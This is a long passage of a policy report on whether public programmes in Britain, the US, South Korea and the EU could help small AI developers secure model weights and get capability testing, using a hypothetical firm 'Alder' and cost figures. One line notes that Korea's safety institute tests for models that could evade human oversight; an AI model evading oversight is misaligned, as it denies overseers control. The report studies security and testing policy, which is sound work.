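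Cosine, a London company founded in 2022, received 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to train a model that writes software. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, adds that the programme's venture arm secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. The government has similar rights over future investment in several of the other companies.

A full award of a million chip-hours is worth about $1.35 million, based on figures in IFP's essay on compute zones. Building a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 a chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds $552 a year, so a chip that runs all year costs about $1.35 an hour, not counting the cost of running the site. Alder's move to SL3 would cost $25 million a year on the invented figures used earlier, so the money saved on computing would cover very little of it.

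The award is also too small to train a frontier model from scratch. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips, and a cluster of that size would use up a million GPU hours in 40 hours. Newer chips do more work per hour, but not enough to change this. A start-up could use the award to adapt an open-weight model or train a specialised one. Thieves would often gain little from such a model that they couldn't download free, so weak protection would matter less. Models for biology may be an exception, because a fairly small one could have dangerous abilities that general models lack.

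It is unclear which security rules apply to start-ups on Isambard-AI, or whether an award includes security advice or a test by AISI. The selection criteria in the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a pilot call from 2025, covered the project's fit with a priority area, its ambition or need for the machine, and the applicant's experience of frontier research on AI chips, but not how the applicant would protect its weights. Security rules may still apply, because computing centres usually put them in their terms of use.

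Isambard-AI is an unlikely candidate for SL5 because of its other users. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* invites researchers from universities and industry, including first-time users and people testing new code, to apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours. The SL5 Task Force's ban on untested and unsigned programs would make a research machine much less useful. The operator could isolate part of Isambard-AI for sensitive models, but that part would need its own network and administrators to offer much protection against a state attacker.

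In its first three months the programme received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 335,000 hours per application. The programme doubled the computing available to start-ups in June but still has to turn many applicants away. It says it favours "strategically significant" companies, so it is selecting for commercial and national promise, as an industrial subsidy does.

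Britain could add testing to these awards quite cheaply. The UK government guaranteed dedicated computing for both the Sovereign AI Unit and AISI in its compute roadmap. If a start-up trains a biological model on a public machine, AISI could test it there before the start-up takes it away, and the government could provide the GPU hours for the tests. AISI would probably never choose to test such a small model otherwise. The start-ups would have little reason to object to the delay, since they are already waiting for free computing.

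### Speed in exchange for security

IFP's special compute zones, proposed in early 2025, are meant for much larger companies, which can afford chips but may wait years for power plants, transmission lines and permits. IFP wants the government to choose regions, partly on federal land, where these companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts each. Five gigawatts can power four million of Nvidia's B200 chips, assuming one kilowatt per chip and a quarter more for overheads such as cooling.

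The government would speed up environmental reviews and lend money for new power plants. It could also use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, to make manufacturers fill these projects' orders for turbines and transformers first. In return, everyone who builds, operates or uses the clusters would have to invest in protection against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP doesn't specify a RAND security level, but SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop such attackers.

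Alder's earlier choice shows why IFP relies on speed. Alder would accept SL3 only if it saved more than $27 million a year on electricity. Electricity costs $552 a year per chip, about 5% of the yearly cost of the hardware. Even free power would therefore not save enough until Alder had about 49,000 chips, nearly twice as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. With 5,000 chips, Alder would save less than $3 million a year. A large developer may still accept expensive security to open a cluster two years sooner, because it can't get that time elsewhere.

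IFP would start by holding companies to existing federal standards. These include Level 3 of the Defense Department's certification for contractors that hold sensitive information, and FedRAMP High, the government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. NIST's rules for secure software and encryption hardware would also apply. IFP acknowledges that these standards are incomplete and not well suited to protecting AI data centres from the best attackers.

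The government would therefore supply some of the missing protection itself. Intelligence agencies would:

- advise builders on how foreign states might steal from or sabotage a site
- help screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data
- track shipments of equipment and inspect devices before they enter the building
- attack the finished site regularly to find its weaknesses.

Energy and defence officials would help with the design. These services are in-kind support even though the building and chips would be private.

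The government could most easily enforce the bargain through loans. Once it has granted a permit and the building is up, it has little leverage left in threatening to withhold help. A loan lasts for years and can carry conditions. IFP cites the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories and let the Commerce Department demand regular security reports and take money back from companies that broke the terms.

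A new developer could not build a five-gigawatt cluster, but it might rent part of one. The operator would then spread the cost of guards, inspections and special equipment over many tenants. Alder would still have to meet the rules for users and accept slower work. It would also depend on the operator to reserve capacity for it, because IFP designed the partnership around top laboratories and computing firms, which would probably want most of the chips for themselves.

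### Data centres on Department of Energy land

DOE has begun to open federal land to AI companies, which resembles the first half of IFP's bargain. In April 2025 it identified 16 of its sites as possible data centre locations, and in July it chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River (DOE 2025). A fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio, has since progressed further than those four.

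| Site | Plan | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10-gigawatt data centre | Groundbreaking in March 2026; lease unfinished in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8-gigawatt data centre | Developer chosen in July 2026; final contracts still to come |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1-gigawatt data centre | Company chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two plots offered to developers | DOE turned down the proposals for now |
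| Idaho National Laboratory | Proposals invited in autumn 2025 | Outcome unclear |

None of these data centres was reported to be running by autumn 2026. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, spoke at the Portsmouth groundbreaking (Newsday, 2026). In late August a DOE spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing and signing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases, but he did not rule out a data centre at Oak Ridge later (Hellbender Press, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026).

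At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield would develop and run the data centre, and NextEra Energy would build the power supply. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) values the project at more than $100 billion, all privately funded, and expects construction to finish in 2031. The Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the project's own publicity, says the data centre could open as early as 2028. The project would cost more than the tens of billions of dollars that IFP expects for its SL5 programme.

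DOE offers land that already has power lines, water and fibre cables, but companies must supply everything else, including any secure facility. NNSA's request for proposals at Savannah River required the tenant to finance, build, own and operate the data centre, and to dismantle it at the end. Applicants there and at Oak Ridge were to be judged on their technology, finances and plans for obtaining permits, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. A company could meet all three criteria and still protect its model weights poorly.

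The announcement for Paducah names neither an AI developer that will use the site nor a standard for protecting models. At Savannah River, NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate, and any lease must pass "safety and security evaluations". NNSA did not explain what these would examine, and they may be mainly meant to protect the nuclear site from the data centre. Even if the data centre stood inside the federal reservation's fence, the fence would do little to stop a hacker or a dishonest employee of the tenant.

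DOE could still write more into a lease, including a security level, a right to inspect, and help from the national laboratories, which have experience building secure computers. Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, called the Oak Ridge offer "more than a ground lease" and a chance for companies to work with the laboratories, as reported in DOE's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. DOE's best chance to get these terms is before it signs, while the companies want the land and the designs can still change. If Paducah opens in 2028, Brookfield will have to settle its layout before the SL5 Task Force expects anyone to be ready for SL5.

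A lease could also reserve space for new developers. One per cent of Paducah's planned power is 18 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 14,000 B200 chips. Several companies of Alder's size could train and run models in a separate hall with its own network and staff, under much better protection than they could arrange alone. Brookfield would lose some rent and would probably want compensation. The hall would have to be part of the original design, because later conversion would probably cost more.

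## Shared secure networks and free cyber defence for small US defence suppliers

The US military buys parts and services from many companies too small to employ a security specialist. A machine shop with five employees may hold drawings of a missile part that a foreign state would like to copy. If a spy steals them, the shop may lose a customer, but the harm to soldiers who rely on the missile could be much greater. The shop therefore has the same reason as Alder to spend too little on security.

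The Defense Department first tried to solve this problem with contract conditions. It now also pays for some of the security, because many small firms could not afford to meet the conditions.

### What the rules cost a small firm

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is how the department checks that suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. It has three levels, and each contract states which one the supplier needs. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for routine contract information. Level 2 protects controlled unclassified information, which includes many engineering drawings, and uses the NIST standard SP 800-171. Level 3 adds stronger measures for a small subset of suppliers. The department expects its rules to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense publishes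 final rule to implement and enforce cybersecurity standards*.

The department estimated the cost per firm when it proposed the current version of the rules in December 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reveals updated cost estimates for CMMC implementation* gives these figures:

| Cost | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, every year | Nearly $6,000 | About $4,000 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, every three years | Over $37,000 | Nearly $49,000 |
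| Level 2 certification by an outside assessor, every three years | Nearly $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| Extra security for Level 3, one-off cost | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Extra security for Level 3, recurring cost | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

The Level 1 and Level 2 figures cover only the cost of proving compliance, not the security measures themselves. Older contract clauses had already required those measures, some since 2016 and the rest since the end of 2017, so the department assumed that suppliers had paid for them. A firm that had ignored the older clauses would face a much larger bill.

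Other estimates are far higher. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small companies, put the cost per certification at $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The Defense Department cited these figures to justify pausing part of the programme, so it had a reason to prefer high ones. In November 2026, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, gave a House subcommittee a figure between these and the lower estimates. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for preparation, repairs and an outside assessment.

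The department estimates that a small firm pays 89% of what a larger one pays for an outside Level 2 certification. That is about $10,500 per employee in a firm of ten, compared with $118 in a firm of 1,000.

In July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, suspended the requirement for outside assessments, four months before it was due to start. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Suppliers must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government inspects some of them.

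Self-assessment is a weak check. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that suppliers' scores have reached a record high, but that suppliers doubt the scores are right. Outside assessment has limits too, because it records a firm's compliance at one moment and compliance "doesn't equal security", according to Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer.

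### How the Army's shared enclave works

In October 2024, the Army announced Next-Generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE), a pilot programme for small suppliers. It would give each firm a protected online workspace for its sensitive work.

An enclave saves money mainly by reducing the number of computers a firm has to secure. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) applies to every system that handles protected information, helps secure it, or is not isolated from it. If the machine shop keeps its missile drawings on an office computer that shares a network with the accounts computer, the owner's laptop and the lathe controllers, it has to secure all of them. If it keeps the drawings in a separate cloud workspace, it has to secure only the workspace and the few devices that can open it.

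The Army planned for the enclave to cover email, storage, word processing, support for business operations, software development and digital engineering, according to the U.S. Army's *Request for Information* (2024). The pilot has started with the simplest of these. Exostar's *A Standardized Pathway to Cybersecurity Compliance for the Defense Industrial Base*, a white paper from one of the companies that run the service, describes secured versions of office software such as Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Software development and manufacturing are to follow.

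Private providers, not the Army, run the workspaces. In May 2026 the Army chose eight from 31 bidders, according to Washington Technology's *Army's NCODE pilot takes shape with eight-company cyber pool* (2026). They will compete for orders under a contract worth up to $49 million that lasts until May 2031. The U.S. Army's *NEXT-GEN COMMERCIAL OPERATIONS in DEFENDED ENCLAVES (NCODE) for SMALL BUSINESS* now describes the programme as a marketplace in which small firms deal directly with approved providers.

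The providers disagree about how much their customers should share. Some propose a single environment for everyone. Others give each firm its own section of the cloud, called a tenant, so that customers share only support, monitoring and some security services. Summit 7, a provider that uses separate tenants, reports that small firms often worry about who owns the tenant and the data in it. A new AI developer would have the same worry about its weights.

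### Who pays for NCODE and who has joined

The Army and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, have paid for most of the pilot. Its initial budget was $26 million over two years (Freedberg, 2024). Exostar tells suppliers that they will pay nothing at first, but what they will pay later is less clear. On its page, the Army promises a "low-cost solution" and business-to-business transactions, which suggests that firms will eventually pay at least part of the price.

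Summit 7's *What is NCODE?* estimates that a participant saves about $100,000 on infrastructure, licences, outside security services and assessment preparation. It also says the pilot could take up to 1,000 firms. If the Army spent the full $49 million on 1,000 firms, each would receive $49,000 over five years, about half of the claimed saving. Savings from sharing the network might cover the difference, or the firms might have to pay it themselves. Summit 7 will earn money from the programme, and it cites no independent evaluation of either figure.

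It is unclear how many firms have joined, because the providers report capacity rather than enrolment. Summit 7 also says it is preparing for up to 150,000 users in the first year of the full programme. In June 2026 another provider, ATX Defense (2026), reported that more than 300 organisations were using its compliance software and more than 70 defence contractors had been certified through it. The company has sold that software since 2024, so these figures don't show how many firms came through NCODE. At that point the marketplace had not opened, and the details of how firms would get access were still unsettled.

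The Army identified candidates for the pilot and a provider then contacted them, so firms could not sign up on their own. According to Summit 7, the programme serves contractors with two to ten employees. Exostar's paper addresses small businesses that work on Golden Dome, so the Army seems to have started with suppliers to a programme it cares about. It might have chosen other firms if it had looked for those with the worst security.

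The present budget could not cover the whole supply chain, because places for nearly 230,000 small firms at $49,000 each would cost more than $11 billion. Many of those firms handle only routine information and would not need one, but the Army would still have to ration places or charge for them.

### What the firm still has to do

NCODE's first set of tools could help firms meet most of the security controls, ExecutiveGov reported. Army undersecretary Gabe Camarillo was too optimistic when he said, as the Army announced NCODE, that "all of the department's requirements would be met by operating in this environment" (U.S. Army, *Army announces effort to help small business meet cybersecurity requirements*, 2024).

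The provider and the firm divide the work using a shared responsibility matrix, a table that lists each requirement and who must meet it. For the machine shop, the provider might install updates, watch for intrusions and keep the activity logs. The shop would still have to decide which employees may see the missile drawings, train them, and close a worker's account on the day he leaves. It would also pay for any outside assessment, which the $100,000 saving does not cover.

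Some of the information also has to leave the enclave. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, told the House subcommittee that workers need printed drawings beside their machines. Her firm also sends work such as heat treatment to specialists, and she can't remove the sensitive parts of a drawing because the specialists need them to do the job. An enclave could give the specialists a place to read the drawing, but it can't protect a drawing once it has been printed.

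The supplier's contract makes it legally responsible for the data even when someone else runs its computers. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle government claims about their security. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the allegations included storing protected documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met the required standard. The government did not identify any specific theft of data. Using a provider vetted by the Army should make that mistake less likely.

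### Free services from the NSA

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center also offers free cybersecurity services to defence suppliers. A company can qualify if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. Unlike NCODE, these services protect the network a firm already has, so the firm doesn't have to move its work.

The simplest service filters web addresses. Before a computer opens a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a directory server. An enrolled firm changes a setting so that these requests go to a server that checks each site's name against a list of malicious ones. If an employee clicks a link to a listed site in a fake email, the server withholds the address and the page does not load. The filter can also stop malicious software already inside the firm from contacting its operator, because such software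 often looks up a name to do so. An attacker can get round the filter by using a name that nobody has listed yet, connecting directly to a numerical address, or logging in with a stolen password.

A second service scans the firm's systems from the internet, as an attacker would. It may find a forgotten server or a remote-access device that lacks an important update. The NSA then tells the firm which faults to fix first, but the firm has to fix them itself. The agency also shares intelligence about foreign hackers' methods and targets. The intelligence helps larger suppliers most, because a five-person shop may have nobody who can use it.

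The harm such services prevent is hard to measure. A filter's operator can count blocked requests, but one infected laptop may request the same address thousands of times. Comparing break-ins at enrolled and unenrolled firms would be more useful, though careful firms may be more likely to enrol. The Army could avoid that problem in NCODE by offering scarce places at random among similar firms, then testing the security of those that were offered a place and those that weren't.

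### What would work for an AI developer

Besides its AI chips, Alder has an ordinary office with email, payroll records, laptops and files that describe how it trains its models. Intruders often start with such systems and then move on to more valuable ones. The NSA's filter and scans would suit Alder's office with almost no changes. If Alder sold its model to the Defense Department, it could probably enrol as a supplier. The government would have to widen the eligibility rules to include developers that don't sell to the military. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the NSA to work with industry on protecting advanced AI, might give the government a reason to do so.

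A shared office enclave could also protect Alder's written training methods, which, like the shop's drawings, are short, valuable and easy to copy. In either case, the enclave would not protect what employees print or remember.

Defence suppliers and AI developers both benefit from having fewer systems that need strong protection. Lattie said the department's own task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information could do the most to limit how many companies face the costs of CMMC. An AI developer can identify its sensitive information more easily, because it can usually list the files that contain its weights and checkpoints. If most of its researchers can work without direct access to the full model, as Nevo believes, it can apply the strictest rules to a small part of the company.

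A responsibility matrix would be even more useful in an AI enclave than in NCODE. Anthropic's trouble with Mythos Preview began with a contractor's access, and managing such access is a task that two organisations can each leave to the other. Before moving its weights into a government building, Alder should know who approves new users, who removes old ones and who responds to alarms at night.

The suppliers' doubtful scores are a warning for AI policy, because the SL5 Task Force would let each company's security chief certify the company's own sites. If a new developer needed the certificate to win customers or public money, its security chief would be as tempted as a small contractor to mark generously.

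### Why model weights need more than this

NCODE could start quickly because companies already sold secure office software, so the Army only had to choose providers and pay them. That would not work for a training cluster at SL4 or SL5, because nobody sells one. Before a government could offer Alder a choice of eight approved providers, it would have to pay at least one of them to develop such a cluster.

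Securing an AI developer also costs far more than protecting a small defence supplier. NCODE's five-year budget would cover less than two years of Alder's hypothetical SL3 bill of $25 million a year. A provider can protect another small office at little extra cost, but training a model can occupy thousands of chips that no other customer can use at the same time.

CMMC also requires less protection than SL5. Level 2 is not designed for the kind of attack SL5 is meant to stop, which a leading state might mount to steal a frontier model's weights but is unlikely to mount for the drawings of one bracket. Even Level 3, which IFP would use as a starting point for its special compute zones, is not a standard for model weights. The department's estimate of $21.1 million for a larger firm is a rough guide to the cost of Level 3, excluding the cost of securing checkpoints and the traffic between chips.

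The NIST standard behind Level 2 is mainly about keeping information secret, but Alder also has to prevent tampering. An intruder's change to a model's weights is much harder to spot than a changed measurement in a drawing, which an inspector may notice when the part doesn't fit.

In one respect weights are easier to guard than drawings, because a capped link can make them take days or years to steal. A thief can email a folder of drawings in seconds, and the shop can't slow its connection enough to prevent this without stopping its own work. The shop must also send its drawings to other companies, while Alder can sell answers from its model without sending out the weights. NCODE has no need for such a cap, so its providers will not gain experience with the measure that may matter most for AI.

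The most important difference is probably why the customer takes part. A defence supplier that refuses to protect its data can lose its contracts, so it has good reason to accept free help with a duty it already has. That duty still has some effect now that outside assessments have stopped. Redspin, a company that carries out such assessments, surveyed defence firms in summer 2026 and found that 78.2% were continuing towards certification or already had it at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Another 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. Redspin benefits from demand for certification, and firms that care about certification may have been more likely to respond.

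Alder has no such duty unless it sells to the government. Based on the figures used earlier, it would turn down even a free enclave because working there would slow it down. To get developers to use an AI enclave, a government would have to make the security compulsory, buy their models, or offer something else they want, such as chips.

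## Support for new and small AI developers in South Korea and the European Union

South Korea lends advanced chips to AI developers that officials select through a competition. A company like Alder wants such chips far more than it wants security. The European Union (EU) helps small firms comply with its AI law and try out their products, and any firm that meets published criteria can use its main scheme. Neither programme protects model weights or systematically tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

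### How South Korea chose its teams

The South Korean government launched its independent foundation model project in June 2025 (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A foundation model is a general model that companies can adapt to many uses. The government wanted Korean foundation models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best.

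In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage. Upstage was the only start-up among them, according to Segye Ilbo's *'국가대표 AI 프로젝트' 베일 벗었다… '톱5' 서바이벌 돌입*. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months until one or two remained.

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, scores from ten experts for 35, and scores from 49 professional users for 25. Digital Today reported that the experts also read the teams' training logs to check who had built each model. The ministry dropped NC AI for a low score and Naver Cloud for failing the independence test, although Naver had enough points. The test allowed open-source software but required teams to start from blank weights and do all the training themselves. According to the Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in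 Korea's sovereign AI project*, the ministry found that Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models.

The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it invited applications for the extra place. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, did not apply. In *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026), a start-up official said that forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small company. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with a very small research team.

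Motif lasted one round. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the points from August:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark, including safety | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
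| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif's model did best on the international benchmark, and the ministry called it the strongest from any country except the United States and China. Without the 25 points decided by users, Motif would have come second with 51.7 and LG would have been eliminated instead with 50.1. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, said Motif had done less well on usability, which is plausible for a company made up mostly of researchers. Motif replied that users who knew which company had built each model might have favoured the better-known companies.

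The ministry was slow to publish the scores. It thought that naming the leaders in January had stigmatised the other teams, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). It released the full scores nine days after the result, once Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the ministry promised a final decision on Motif's objection within 15 days.

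### Chips, data and staff

South Korea's state support covers chips, engineering costs and access to data, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. The government provided about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and planned to provide about 1,000 in the second half, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). It is unclear whether these figures are per team or for all teams combined.

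A thousand chips running for six months provide about 4.4 million GPU hours. Even if three teams shared these hours equally, each would get nearly 1.5 million, about 50% more than the largest British award to a start-up. That is enough to train a sizeable model from scratch, as the project requires.

Some public researchers also worked on the models, including those at ETRI, a government-funded research institute in NC AI's consortium. The chosen companies can also call themselves "K-AI companies", which may help them win customers.

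None of the reported support is for security. The government does not seem to have offered the teams security engineers, a guarded data centre or a trial attack on their systems. LG and SK Telecom are large companies that can presumably arrange these themselves, but Upstage and Motif are closer to Alder's position.

### What the Korean AI Safety Institute tested

South Korea's public testing body, the Korea AI Safety Institute, helped assess the five teams' models for reliability and safety in January. The results went into a 10-point benchmark that also covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

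In August the equivalent benchmark was worth 15 points and had eight parts, two of them on safety. If all eight had counted equally, safety would have been worth 3.75 points out of 100. The parts probably had different weights, because Upstage had the highest raw total but SK Telecom received more points. Kim does not say whether the institute took part this time.

Safety results did not decide who left in August. Motif would still have finished last, 3.1 points behind LG, if the entire Korean benchmark were excluded. The experts may also have rewarded safety, since they gave LG good marks for managing AI risks, but Motif still finishes last if their scores are removed as well. January is less certain because the ministry did not publish NC AI's scores, but safety is unlikely to have made the difference because it was only one part of a 10-point benchmark.

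The published descriptions don't list the safety questions. Benchmarks of this kind usually check whether a model refuses harmful requests or gives offensive answers. They don't measure what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

The Korea AI Safety Institute has a wider remit, and its *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes a visit to the institute, where staff test Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks and examine what agents do on their own.

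But the institute tests models too late to influence their release. It had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models. In the January tests, too, several teams had already put their models online.

The institute is more open about its results than many of its counterparts. In December 2025 it published its first evaluation, of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, which was not in the project. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, both of which were old by then.

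The ministry could probably have arranged earlier tests without a new law. It was already lending the teams chips and reading their training logs, and it could have required each team, as a condition of using the chips, to give the Korea AI Safety Institute a helpful-only version of its model a few weeks before release. *Vision & Mission* lists support for Korean companies among the institute's tasks, so such tests would fit its purpose.

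### Why the Korean teams had few weights to hide

Several of the teams published their weights. Naver Cloud and Upstage had released models openly before the January result, according to ZDNet Korea's *'K-AI' 주도권 잡을 4개 정예팀은…정부, 첫 심사 발표 임박* (2026). Digital Today reported that LG's K-EXAONE was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face reportedly praised the project as a good example of government-led open-source policy. It is unclear whether the government required the teams to release their weights or the teams chose to.

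A thief gains nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download, but a team still has to guard a model against tampering before release, because sabotage would affect every user who downloads it. The team also has to protect unreleased checkpoints and any helpful-only version. Reports of the scoring mention no points for either kind of protection. When the ministry defined independence, it worried about leaks of state secrets, but it wanted to keep control of the model out of foreign hands.

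Late testing is a bigger problem when models are released openly, because nobody could recall the copies if the institute found that a published model could help someone make a pathogen. At present the risk is limited because a criminal can already get a better model. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* put the best Korean model 16 points behind the world leader on the international index in August, and about sixth among open-weight models.

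A second programme could change that. The government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on frontier models, starting in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament that South Korea needed such models partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. If defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws in Korean networks, attackers can use it to find those flaws too, so the government may not want to publish its weights.

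The existing project is continuing alongside the new programme, and its two finalists are due to be chosen in February. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone will use the finalists' models once a Korean frontier model exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define the new programme's goals before it starts. Weight security should be one of those goals, and the budget could easily pay for it. One per cent of the budget would be $35 million, more than the $25 million a year that SL3 would cost Alder on the figures used earlier.

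### The EU's regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI products and includes some help for small firms that have to follow them. Article 57 requires every member state to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The sandboxes in which AISI runs agents are a different thing, isolated software.

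Suppose Alder has a European office and builds a program that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. Alder applies to the national authority, which has three months to decide. The two then agree on a plan for what Alder will test, how and for how long. The authority points out legal problems as they appear and can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that Alder can't reduce.

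At the end of the trial, Alder receives a written record and a report, which it can show to the bodies that check whether its product complies with the Act. If it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any harm it causes to other people.

Article 58 makes all this free for small and medium-sized firms, although the authority may recover exceptional costs. Under EU rules, such a firm has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly sales or no more than €43 million in assets. A new AI developer can own chips worth hundreds of millions of euros and still qualify if its sales are within the limit and no larger company controls it. Firms of this size with an office in the EU also get priority.

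The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved the deadline for member states to open their sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will now begin on 2 December 2027. A firm that waits for the last sandboxes to open would therefore have four months before those duties begin, and the authority could take three of those months to answer its application.

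Spain started early with a pilot and chose 12 AI systems for it in April 2025. That is a small number, but close supervision takes a lot of officials' time.

In Alder's case, a sandbox would do little about the dangers that most concern governments. The authority would check whether the hiring program treats applicants fairly and whether a person can overrule it, but it would not normally check whether the underlying model can break into a hospital network. The Act does not require the authority to employ hackers or biologists, or to give participants a secure place to keep their model weights.

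The Act instead addresses those dangers by placing duties on developers. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A new developer could reach that figure with a fairly modest cluster:

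1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.6 × 10²⁵

If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for six months, a developer with as many chips as South Korea planned to provide in late 2026 could have to test and secure its model under EU law, with no public service to help it do either.

The EU's AI Office can test such models under Article 92, but only to enforce the rules or investigate a risk, so Alder could not request testing as a service. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU-level sandbox, to open in 2028, for products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would suit Alder better than a national sandbox. The AI Office also supervises the largest models, so it has more reason than a national regulator to employ people who can test for dangerous capabilities.

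### Testing and Experimentation Facilities

The EU also helps pay for Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions. There are four networks, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, each with sites in several countries. They began work in January 2023 with a combined five-year budget of about €220 million from the EU and member states, an average of about €11 million a year for each network.

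A start-up with a weeding robot, for example, can use the facilities to run it in a real field and measure how often it pulls up the crop. Small firms pay reduced prices, but it is unclear how many have used them. Under Article 58, national authorities are to direct sandbox participants to the facilities, so the same firm might test its robot in the field and get legal advice in the sandbox.

The facilities are good at testing whether a product works and is physically safe for people nearby. They are not meant for testing whether a language model can write malicious software, which requires different staff and isolated computers. They also do not store model weights for customers. The EU offers start-ups computing time on public supercomputers through a separate programme, AI Factories.

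| | Korean project | EU sandboxes | EU testing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Teams that win a government competition | Any firm that meets the criteria, if there is room | Paying customers, with discounts for small firms |
| Main help | Chips, data and engineering costs | Supervision and legal guidance | Realistic trials of products |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | None reported | Not part of the service | Not part of the service |
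| Weight security | None reported; several teams published their weights | Left to the firm | Left to the firm |

### Access by right and access by selection

In Britain and the United States, a developer gets a government test by negotiating an agreement, which favours companies that officials already know. The European rules are better for an unknown developer like Alder, which could read the criteria, apply without an invitation and expect an answer in three months.

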